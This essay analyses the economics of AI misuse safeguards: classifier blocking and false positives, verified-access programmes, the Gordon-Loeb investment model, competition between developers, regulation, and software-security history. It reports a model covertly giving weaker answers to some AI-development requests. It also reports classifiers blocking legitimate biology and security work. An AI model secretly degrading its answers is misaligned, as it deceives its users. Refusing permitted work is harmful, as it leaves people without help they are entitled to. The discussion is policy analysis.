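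A customer loses less when a request is handed to a weaker model than when it is refused. Fable 5's system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, says that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because of this handover. Security customers lose Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 but still get an answer. Businesses that connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had switched the handover on.

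Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, but Anthropic has since narrowed the blocking. In August, it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) an update that reduced biology-related handovers by about 85%. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with expert advice, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but the model still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not rely on it.

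After the June government order, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier that stopped the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic promised in *Made with Fable 5.1* that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed the new model to look for software vulnerabilities. The classifier may also have become more accurate, but the 60% figure doesn't measure by how much.

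Anthropic's figures also leave out some of the harmless work that its classifiers block. The company counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks something it was not intended to block. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own network. A tester who has the owner's permission is doing nothing harmful but still loses the model's help, and Anthropic wouldn't count this as a false positive.

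Monitoring can drive customers away as well. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic later worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps these records in the customer's own cloud storage. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without the storage requirement.

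### Complaints and Anthropic's reasons

Security researchers complained about Fable 5 as soon as it came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, said it rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

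Goldman's article is mainly about a different restriction, under which Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to some requests for help with advanced AI development. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers were so angry that the company apologised within a day or so and made the restriction visible. Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Still, the episode suggests that the share of requests affected is a poor guide to how much goodwill a developer loses.

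*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how a refusal delayed a security team's response to a break-in. An OpenAI model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but the model refused, and switching to an open-weight model took time. Bianco, who works at Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. But attackers who need the strongest hosted models face the same safeguards as defenders, and usually stricter ones than verified defenders do.

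Anthropic expected complaints and gave two main reasons for accepting them. One was that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. The other was that broad blocking let the company sell the model for everything else while it worked on more precise classifiers. Waiting for those classifiers would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

### Verified access for professionals

Verifying customers helps with work that a classifier can't judge from the text alone. Anthropic counts penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) as such work.

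In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with less blocking than in the models sold to everyone. A similar programme covers the life sciences. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

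Verifying customers lets a developer recover some of the sales it loses through blocking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the version that vetted customers use. The developer has to check applicants and watch for stolen accounts, and Anthropic has not published what this costs. Verification also takes time, so it helps a security team only if they apply before an emergency. Anthropic announced an access programme for biologists when it launched Fable 5 in June, but in September it had enrolled only its first participants and had not yet opened the programme to scientists more widely.

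### Which cost is the largest?

Blocked requests cost a developer money when they lead customers to leave, buy less or never sign up. The invented developer makes $1 billion a year after computing costs, so each 1% of sales it loses costs about $10 million. That equals what it spends on running classifiers at the new 1% overhead and far exceeds what it would spend on a bug bounty. A 5% loss would cost as much as employing its 100 staff.

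A delayed release can cost more than blocked requests. If the hypothetical developer launched a month late, it would lose about $83 million, or less if some customers bought an older model in the meantime. Blocked requests would have to reduce a year's sales by more than 8% to cause the same loss.

Anthropic's decisions suggest that it, too, considered delay worse than restricting the model. It blocked almost all biology questions for about two months rather than hold the model back. It wanted the public to have the model's benefits sooner, so revenue may not have been the deciding factor. It had earlier limited the first model of this class to selected organisations from April until June while it improved the safeguards. There is no public figure for the sales it lost in those months.

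Blocked requests are probably the largest day-to-day cost of safeguards now that computing is cheap, unless very few customers leave because of them. Staff may cost more than blocked requests at a developer whose customers rarely ask about biology or security, and a long delay may cost more than everything else. A shortage of computing power would reduce the cost of both delay and blocking, because a developer with more customers than it can serve can replace some of those it loses. Anthropic, for example, expected very high demand for Fable 5 and limited how subscribers could use it.

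### Costs that favour large developers

Research, training data and red-teaming cost about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The invented developer's $50 million staff bill is 2.5% of its revenue, but the same bill would be half the revenue of a competitor earning $100 million. The competitor could save money by copying published methods, although Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect their own system. Developers also have to repeat some of the work for each new model. A probe, for example, uses the internal numbers of one model, so the next model needs a new probe.

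The cost of running classifiers grows with use, as do the costs of blocked requests, account reviews and identity checks. These costs take up a similar share of revenue at large and small developers that serve similar customers. But the same classifier could cost a small company that sells mainly to biologists or security teams a much larger share of its sales than it would a company with a general audience.

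Large developers may also be able to reduce false positives more easily, because they see more of them. Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic partly to find harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly flag. A company with a thousandth of the traffic would need much longer to collect as many examples, and its customers would keep having harmless requests flagged in the meantime.

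## Comparing the spending that pays the developer with the spending that serves the public

A developer that pays for only part of the harm from jailbreaks spends too little on safeguards. To estimate the shortfall, an analyst needs to know how quickly spending reduces the risk. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides a model of this relationship that economists still use. It describes a company protecting its own information, such as a customer list, and assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the last. The same calculation applies to a developer whose AI model might help someone attack a stranger, except that the developer doesn't pay for most of the damage.

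### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model needs four quantities, given here in terms of jailbreaks:

- *v* is the probability that serious misuse happens within a year if the developer spends nothing on safeguards.
- *L* is the harm it would cause, in dollars.
- *z* is the developer's yearly spending on safeguards.
- *α* (alpha) measures how fast spending reduces the risk.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves that link spending to risk. The simplest curve in the first family is:

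*S*(*z*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)

Here *S*(*z*) is the risk that remains after the developer has spent *z*. If *α* is 0.1 per million dollars, the first $10 million halves the risk, the next $20 million halves it again, and the next $40 million halves it a third time.

The total yearly cost is the expected harm that remains plus the spending itself:

total cost = *S*(*z*) × *L* + *z*

An extra dollar of spending reduces the expected harm by *αvL* / (*αz* + 1)². Spending is worthwhile as long as this amount exceeds one dollar, so the best level is where it equals one. At that point (*αz* + 1)² = *αvL*, which gives:

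best *z* = (√(*αvL*) − 1) / *α*

If *αvL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of harm, and the best spending is zero.

Gordon and Loeb instead multiply the loss by the chance that anyone attacks and use *v* only for the chance that an attack succeeds. The answer is the same, because the formula depends only on the product of *v* and *L*.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that serious misuse has a 20% chance each year without safeguards and would cause $2 billion of harm, and that *α* is 0.1 per million dollars. The expected harm without safeguards is then $400 million a year.

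For society as a whole, *αvL* is 40 and the best spending is about $53 million a year. This reduces the risk from 20% to 3.2%. The remaining expected harm is $63 million, so the total cost is about $116 million.

If the developer's private share is 5%, it stands to lose $100 million instead of $2 billion. *αvL* is then 2, and the developer's best spending is about $4 million. The risk remains at 14%, and the total cost to society is about $287 million.

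Spending $4 million makes financial sense for the developer. It reduces the developer's expected loss from $20 million to $14 million, leaving it about $2 million better off than if it had spent nothing. If it instead spent the $53 million that would serve the public, its yearly total of spending plus expected loss would rise from $18 million to $56 million.

| Developer's private share | Developer's spending | Remaining risk | Total cost to society |
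|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% or less | $0 | 20% | $400 million |
| 5% | $4 million | 14% | $287 million |
| 10% | $10 million | 10% | $210 million |
| 25% | $22 million | 6.3% | $148 million |
| 50% | $35 million | 4.5% | $124 million |
| 100% | $53 million | 3.2% | $116 million |

Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in the private share. Raising it from 2.5% to 10% saves society $190 million a year, while raising it from 50% to 100% saves only $8 million. If the example is roughly right, a government could close most of the gap without making developers pay for all the harm.

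The spending figure should include every cost of safeguards, including those to honest users. Suppose that for every dollar the developer spends, honest users lose another 50 cents because the model wrongly refuses them. Safeguards then cost society more, and the public optimum falls from $53 million to about $42 million. A developer that ignored its users' losses would still spend $4 million, so the gap would narrow from $49 million to about $38 million.

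### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families of curves, a company should never spend more than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the loss it expects without extra protection. For the simple curve used here, the limit is 25%. The public optimum of $53 million is below that limit, at about 13% of the $400 million expected harm.

The limit under the rule depends on whose losses the developer counts. It is about $7 million if the developer counts only its own expected loss of $20 million, and $147 million if it counts everyone's. Because the rule leaves that choice open, a developer could follow it and still spend much less than the public needs.

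The proof also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average losses. It assumes that protection improves smoothly and that the company already has a security team, so new measures add no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. This exclusion matters for biological weapons, because a society that fears the worst case would want to spend more than the formula implies.

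Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every curve that met their basic assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it doesn't, by finding curves for which the best spending comes close to half the expected loss. Suppose that spending $400 million would remove the risk in the example entirely, and that spending half that would leave a quarter of the risk. Society should then spend about $200 million. Willemson also showed that the best spending can approach 100% of the expected loss if one technical condition on the curve's smoothness is dropped. In that case, each dollar removes slightly more than a dollar of expected harm until almost none is left, so society should keep spending until that point.

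On the curve with the 50% optimum, the share of the harm that the developer bears matters even more. The first dollar prevents only two dollars of harm, so a developer that bears less than half would spend nothing. On the original curve, a developer would start spending once it bore just 2.5%.

*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the model, accepts that the 37% rule can fail, though mathematicians have extended it to a wide range of curves. Willemson credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which include S-shaped curves. On such a curve, early spending achieves little, further spending achieves a lot, and then returns diminish. The best choice is either to spend nothing or to spend enough to get past the slow start.

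As a developer spends more on jailbreak resistance, the harm prevented may follow an S-shaped curve more closely than a smooth one. If the developer blocks nine out of ten jailbreaks that anyone can find online, an attacker can still use the tenth. The first few million dollars might therefore prevent little harm, with the benefit coming only after the developer has closed nearly all the easy gaps.

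### Why fixed costs matter more to the developer

Some safeguards, such as classifiers, have a fixed cost that a developer must pay before they protect anyone.

With a 5% share, the developer gains only $1.7 million a year from spending its preferred $4 million, so it would do better to spend nothing if there were a fixed cost above $1.7 million. Society gains $283 million a year from spending $53 million, so a fixed cost just above $1.7 million would not change the public optimum.

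If the fixed cost were $7 million a year, about what one classifier research project might cost in staff time, the developer would need a private share of at least 8.4% to have any reason to start spending. Just above that threshold, it would spend about $15 million, including the fixed cost. A small change in a developer's expected losses can therefore change its spending greatly if it pushes the private share past the threshold, or not at all if the share stays below it.

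In Gordon and Loeb's second family of curves, very weak systems are extremely expensive to protect, so a company also has reason to spend nothing on them and concentrate on those of middling vulnerability. In one of their examples, spending pays only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. A developer might reason the same way about cybersecurity, where harmful requests look much like ordinary programming, and spend its money on preventing biological misuse instead. For the public, the better choice would also depend on how much harm each kind of misuse could do.

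The original model also treats the number of attacks as fixed. Real attackers look for easy targets and give up on hard ones. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends. In such a model, safeguards stop some attacks and discourage others.

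### When several developers sell similar models

The calculation so far has assumed a single developer. When there are several, the protection each one buys depends on what the others do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes three ways many people's efforts can combine to make a system reliable.

In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Developers that report jailbreaks to one another roughly fit this case, because each report adds to what they all know. Each developer is tempted to use the others' reports and contribute few of its own.

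In the weakest-link case, reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort. This case applies when attackers can switch to whichever model is easiest to break.

In the best-shot case, protection depends only on the greatest single effort. One laboratory that invents a better classifier and publishes the method can protect every developer willing to copy it. The danger is that each developer waits for another to do the research.

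The weakest-link case usually fits safeguards on rival models best. Suppose two developers sell models that are equally useful to attackers, and every attacker picks the one that is easier to break. With the numbers from the example, the public optimum is about $35 million for each developer, which leaves a 4.5% risk. This is less than the $53 million optimum for a single developer because society must pay for the same protection twice. If one developer spent $53 million and the other spent $4 million, the risk would still be 14%.

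However, either developer can avoid being the weakest by outspending the other. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* includes a weakest-target game, in which attackers go after the least protected player. If both developers spend $4 million and attackers divide evenly between them, each expects to lose about $7 million a year. A developer that spends slightly more than its rival avoids that loss because all the attackers go after the rival.

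The rival may then raise its own spending, but only up to a point. A developer that falls behind and attracts every attacker can still limit its total cost to $18 million by spending $4 million and accepting the remaining loss. So neither developer will spend more than $18 million to stay ahead, which is about half of what the public needs each to spend. The leader's extra spending also just moves attackers to the other model unless that model's developer spends more too.

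A developer saves money by diverting attackers to a rival's model only if attackers know which model is weaker and victims know which one was used. Even then, the developer saves nothing if the rival's failure brings new rules or lost sales for the whole industry.

When a model can do something no other model can, only its own developer's spending matters until competitors catch up, so the single-developer calculation applies instead of the weakest-link case. For tasks that open-weight models can already do, the weakest link is beyond any developer's control.

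Most cases fall between these two. Suppose open-weight models would allow 60% of the harm in the example to happen anyway. A hosted model's safeguards could then prevent at most $160 million of expected harm a year, and the spending that best serves the public would fall from $53 million to $30 million. The developer would still spend $4 million if it paid for 5% of the harm done through its own model, because it pays less when an attacker goes elsewhere, even if the attacker succeeds there.

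### When the customer bears the harm

A business that builds a product on someone else's model may have to apologise to customers or pay a fine when the model misbehaves, so it has a reason to pay the developer for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines how well this incentive works when one developer supplies several competing firms.

In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The developer first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. Each agency then negotiates a fee for access and decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for travellers.

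The developer's safety work helps every travel agency at once, though it is less suited to the travel business than an agency's own safety work. In the basic version of the model, only the agencies pay for accidents. The developer gains because a safer AI model saves the agencies money, and it can ask for part of that saving in its fees. The curve linking safety work to accident costs has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's first family of functions.

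The developer may invest too little because it must share the benefit. Suppose the developer can bargain for half of the value its model adds and charges a fixed subscription. If $1 million of safety work saves the agencies $1.5 million, they would want it done, but the developer won't do it because its fees would rise by only $750,000. The agencies could all agree to pay more, but each negotiates separately and hopes to benefit from what the others pay for.

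This doesn't always make the final chatbot less safe. In Tsoy's model, each agency has a target level of safety and adds whatever training is needed to reach it. As long as the agencies are adding training, they make up for a developer that does less, and the chatbot ends up just as safe at a higher cost. Safety falls only when the developer's work already exceeds the agencies' target, so that they add nothing.

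Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This motive is stronger when their products are very similar. But competition also reduces the profits that agencies use to pay for safety, and in some cases total investment falls.

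In Tsoy's analysis, adding more developers to the market gives the agencies a better alternative and so reduces their fees, but investment stays the same. An agency that switches to an open-weight model has to do all the safety work itself and generally ends up with a less safe product.

Tsoy also considers a developer that has to pay for some accidents. If a regulator shifts part of the accident costs that agencies already pay to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and nobody changes how much they invest. Payments on top of those existing costs can increase investment, provided that safety work can prevent most of the costs. If it can't, the payments mainly make the whole business less profitable.

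These results are a best case for jailbreak resistance. Tsoy studies everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. These errors also mostly harm firms that already pay the developer, so the firms have both a reason and a means to ask for improvements. If developers can underinvest even when their own customers are harmed, they have even less reason to protect people who will never buy from them.

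### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A government might respond by setting a minimum safety level for finished products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make products less safe if it is weak and applies only to the firms that adapt a model.

Their economic model has a general developer and a specialist, such as a company that adapts the developer's AI for hospitals. The developer first decides how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own improvements and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety from the developer, the specialist, or both.

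An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Safety is measured in points, and each point raises revenue by $2 million, which the two companies split equally. Each additional point costs more than the one before, so a company pays $100,000 in total for one point, $400,000 for two and $2.5 million for five.

Without a rule, each company adds five points and the product reaches ten. Each receives $10 million, spends $2.5 million and keeps $7.5 million. The developer has good reason to contribute, because if it stopped, the specialist would still add only five points and the developer's income would fall to $5 million.

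If the regulator requires the finished product to reach nine points, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist has to bring the product to nine anyway. The developer then receives $9 million and spends nothing, up from the $7.5 million it made before. The specialist spends $8.1 million to reach nine points and keeps $900,000, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule lowers the product from ten points to nine.

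In their model, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will have this effect whenever three conditions hold:

- costs rise in the way they do in the example
- both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule
- safety work doesn't make performance work too much more expensive

A rule backfires only when the level it requires is no higher than what the market would have provided, and a rule that applies to the developer alone never backfires.

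Well-chosen rules for both companies can leave both better off. Suppose, in the example, that the developer must contribute at least six points and the finished product must reach twelve. Each company then adds six points, receives $12 million, spends $3.6 million and keeps $8.4 million, compared with $7.5 million before. Both would have preferred this outcome even without the rules, but neither could trust the other to do its share.

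Tsoy's model doesn't reproduce the backfire. In that model, a minimum safety level below what firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one increases safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and leaves out competition and bargaining between firms.

Costs explain much of the difference. In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety work costs the same, so a firm works towards a fixed target and makes up whatever the developer fails to provide. A weak rule doesn't make the firm do more, because it would have filled the gap anyway. In the points example, the specialist adds five points without the rule, whatever the developer has done. The rule forces the specialist to fill a gap it would otherwise have left, and the developer takes advantage of that.

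A regulator would therefore want to know how business customers respond when a developer provides less protection. A weak rule for those customers is useless if they make up the whole difference, and may be harmful if they don't. Under either model, a minimum standard for the developer itself doesn't reduce safety, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

The backfire also requires that the developer was already investing for commercial reasons. In the earlier example, a developer with a private share of 2.5% or less spends nothing on jailbreak resistance, so it would have nothing to cut if a weak rule were imposed on its customers. The backfire is more worrying for errors that annoy paying customers, because developers already have a reason to prevent those.

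Minimum standards do better in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model from the Bank of Canada. In the model, clients can't see how much a firm spends on protecting them, so firms spend too little. A regulator can fix this by requiring a minimum level of spending or by making firms pay for losses that clients now bear. The model has no upstream supplier that could leave the work to someone else.

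### The inputs that nobody has measured

No one has reliably measured the four inputs for AI misuse: the risk without safeguards, the harm, the effect of spending and the developer's private share. Gordon and Loeb warned in 2002 that there was no simple way to find the probabilities even for ordinary computer security.

The risk is hard to estimate because developers know mainly about the misuse they detect. The harm is also hard to estimate, since only the additional damage from AI counts and an attack might have happened even without AI.

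Researchers have measured what it costs to break several models, but estimating the effect of a developer's spending also requires knowing how many people will try, how much damage they will do, and how much the developer spent to raise those costs. Developers don't publish that last figure. Willemson pointed out the same gap in the original model, which doesn't explain how a defender's spending raises the attacker's costs.

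Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to gauge how much of the outside harm from computer breaches the law makes firms pay for. Researchers could use the same method to estimate the private share for jailbreaks once courts have decided enough cases.

In the meantime, an analyst can vary one assumption at a time and see how the answer changes. In this table, the developer's private share is always 5%.

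| Change to the example | Public optimum | Developer's spending | Avoidable yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $53 million | $4 million | $170 million |
| Harm is $200 million | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Harm is $20 billion | $190 million | $35 million | $539 million |
| Spending is a tenth as effective | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Spending is ten times as effective | $19 million | $3 million | $54 million |
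| Every $7 million halves the risk | $37 million | $7 million | $160 million |

The last column compares the total cost to society under the developer's choice with the cost at the public optimum. Changing the risk has the same effect as changing the harm in the same proportion, because the results depend only on their product.

The developer spends too little in every row, but the cost of underspending varies more than fiftyfold. The gap would disappear if the harm were $50 million or less, because nobody would have a reason to spend anything. An analyst can be fairly confident that a developer with a small private share underinvests against serious misuse, but much less confident about the right budget.

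A large budget doesn't prove good protection either. When spending becomes ten times as effective, the amount that best serves the public falls from $53 million to $19 million, even though the remaining risk also falls, from 3.2% to 1%. Measured resistance is therefore a better guide for regulators than spending, which could lead them to mistake an efficient developer for a careless one.

Real developers may well spend more than the example predicts. In the earlier cost estimate, safeguards staff alone cost $50 million a year. With the original numbers, a developer would choose to spend that much only if it bore 90% of the harm. With a 5% share, it would spend that much if serious misuse would cause $36 billion of harm instead of $2 billion. Another possibility is that its leaders care about harm the company will never have to pay for. The size of the budget alone is not enough to tell which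 explanation is right.

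## Checking the reasoning against the history of software security

For decades, software makers have been in a position much like that of AI developers, because criminals exploit flaws in their products and other people suffer much of the damage. We can use their history to test the prediction that a company spends too little on security when it bears only a small share of the damage. The history also shows which outside pressures changed companies' behavior.

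Cash machines provided an early test of this reasoning. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compared countries with different rules on disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks suffered much less.

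American banks also spent less on security than British banks. Gordon and Loeb's model predicts that a company that bears more of the harm will spend more, so the cash machine case supports the prediction that liability improves protection but not the prediction that it raises spending. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), explain that British bank staff became lazy and careless because they knew complaints would not be taken seriously. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence of how large the effect of liability was.

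### Why software makers sold insecure products

Anderson's first explanation is the race to win a market. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to leave. The first product to become popular may therefore keep the market for years. Anderson argues that this makes it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

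Security also made work harder for the outside programmers a new platform needed to attract. Windows 95 came with little protection, and most programs for the more secure Windows NT ran with privileges that bypassed its protection. According to Anderson and Moore, companies commonly neglect security while building their market, then add too much of it later to lock customers in.

Buyers did little to correct this, because they couldn't tell secure software from insecure. Anderson illustrates this with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks either kind is equally likely will offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers soon realise that only lemons are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

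Software buyers face the same problem, and it is worse because the seller may not know how secure the product is either. A company that spends more on security can't easily charge more for it. Vendors put their money into marketing instead of engineering, according to a survey of the field by Moore and Anderson (2011).

Independent evaluation should help, but its value depends on who pays for it. Under an older American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated the products it intended to buy. Under the later international scheme, the Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid a commercial laboratory. Anderson says this encouraged vendors to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. He found the results unsatisfactory in each of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

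Customers harmed by a flaw could rarely recover their losses, because the licence they had accepted disclaimed most liability. The Windows XP licence capped most claims at the price of the software or $5, whichever was greater.

Other victims had never bought the software. Criminals can take over thousands of badly protected computers and use them as a botnet, for example to flood a website with traffic until it fails. The computers' owners may not notice. Anderson cites Varian's observation that someone might happily pay $100 to protect a computer from attack but not even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Such an owner won't choose an operating system because it protects other people, so its maker loses no sales by leaving that protection out.

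### Forcing companies to admit breaches

Governments tried to fix the information problem by making failures public. California's data-breach notification law, which took effect in 2003, required companies to tell people when someone might have stolen their personal data, and by 2018 every US state had such a law. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Schneier describes the purpose as reducing the externality. Notification letters and bad publicity would cost a careless company money, and the people affected could watch their accounts or block new credit.

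In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated the laws' effect using reports of identity theft to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states passed their laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in reports in a state that had just adopted one with the change in states that had not, controlling for income, unemployment, population and other fraud. They found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%.

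In a working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the reduction at 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%) and found no extra benefit from stricter laws, such as those that let victims sue. Schneier reports that they found a reduction of 2% in a still earlier version, which used data only up to 2007.

The laws may have worked better than these numbers suggest. The paper describes the result as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but the regressions in the working version use all reported identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. If breaches caused 35% of the total, the highest share given in the paper, a 5.7% overall fall would mean that the laws prevented about a sixth of the thefts they could affect.

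It is less clear that companies improved their security. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* studied the laws passed from 2003 to 2018 and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. But notification laws also reveal breaches that companies would once have hidden, which could mask an improvement. Consumers may have caused part of the fall in identity theft by taking precautions, though most did little. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

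The effect of a breach notification law seems to depend on its provisions. Kesari (2024) compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of states that had not. The abstract, which Public Citizen published, reports that laws requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10%. Requiring companies to notify consumers, or letting consumers sue, had small effects. Laws that also required notice of low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4%. A regulator can investigate a company that has repeated breaches, but most consumers who receive a notification letter won't.

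### Customers and investors after a breach

Having to disclose a breach should worry companies most if customers leave in response. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) looked for lost sales at Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. Criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the company over several months in 2014, and it seems to have learned of the theft only when a journalist reported it that September.

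The researchers obtained debit card transactions from 302 stores, covering the nine weeks before news of the breach and the eleven weeks after it. All the stores belonged to Home Depot, the breached company, so there were no unaffected stores for comparison. The researchers instead compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away. If angry customers were leaving, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's.

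Sales followed the same path in both groups, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 15%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The method would also miss customers who stopped shopping at Home Depot regardless of where they lived. Hydari and colleagues cite research that found customers of another retailer spent less through the breached part of its business. Some of those customers moved to another part of the business, and the effect faded with time.

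Investors might punish a company even if customers don't. Event studies test this by comparing a company's share price after some news with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing an internet security breach. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significant fall, either overall or by type of breach, type of company or period.

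Other results lie in between. Romanosky and colleagues cite one study that found a short-lived 0.6% fall in share price on the day a privacy breach became public, and another that found a fall only when someone had gained access to confidential information. A brief fall costs a company little unless it is selling shares at the time.

The direct costs are also usually modest. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarises a later study by Romanosky, which found that a typical incident cost about $200,000 and that most cost the company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* cites earlier findings that only 4% of reported breaches led to litigation in federal courts.

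### Was the spending really too low?

These modest costs support an objection to Anderson's account, namely that companies may have been spending sensibly on a minor risk. RAND notes that the typical incident cost about as much as a typical company spent on security in a year. Carrier Management (2016) compares the cost with the 5% of revenue that businesses are said to lose to fraud. Many customers also wanted new features soon, and a more secure Windows that arrived two years late might have served them worse.

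The economists Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin, who opposed notification laws, argued that there was little externality to correct because businesses already bore most of the cost of identity theft. The figures partly support them. In 2005 thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim, but victims themselves lost an average of only $422.

However, the business that pays may not be the one that lost the data. After the Home Depot theft, banks had to replace stolen cards and refund fraudulent purchases. Businesses bore those costs, as Lenard and Rubin said, but the costs were still an externality for Home Depot to the extent that it did not reimburse the banks.

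An analyst also cannot tell from the average cost of an incident whether a company spends the right amount on security. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on security and suffers a $200,000 incident once every five years. Its budget is five times its average loss of $40,000 a year, but the spending may still be justified if it is the reason incidents are so rare. The analyst would need to know how much loss the last dollar of spending prevented, and the RAND figures do not include that.

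Typical incidents are also a poor guide to the worst ones. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, although its quarterly profit was 47% higher a year later. Romanosky's conclusion was about the companies, and he acknowledged that an incident "may be bad for you if you are the victim". The argument that companies spend a near-optimal amount on security is fairly good for stolen card numbers, where banks refund most of the loss, but much weaker for an attack that closes a hospital, because no refund can make up for delayed treatment.

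### Publishing the flaws themselves

A breach reveals a failure at a company that uses software. Security researchers can put pressure on the company that made the software by publishing the flaw.

Organised reporting of flaws began after the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in November 1988. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. People could report a flaw to the centre, which told the vendor privately and published a warning once a fix was ready.

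Some researchers complained that vendors left flaws unfixed for months or years because nobody else knew about them. From 1993, many of them posted details of flaws to a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes before any fix existed. In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a compromise in which it would give vendors 45 days and then normally publish, whether or not they had a fix. This approach, in which the finder and vendor agree to keep a flaw secret for a period before publication, became known as coordinated disclosure.

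Publishing a flaw makes vendors fix it faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that, at any given moment, vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to fix an unfixed flaw if it was public as if it was still secret. Related work by Arora and colleagues, as summarised by Anderson and Moore, found that publication also led to more attacks, although the number of reported flaws fell over time.

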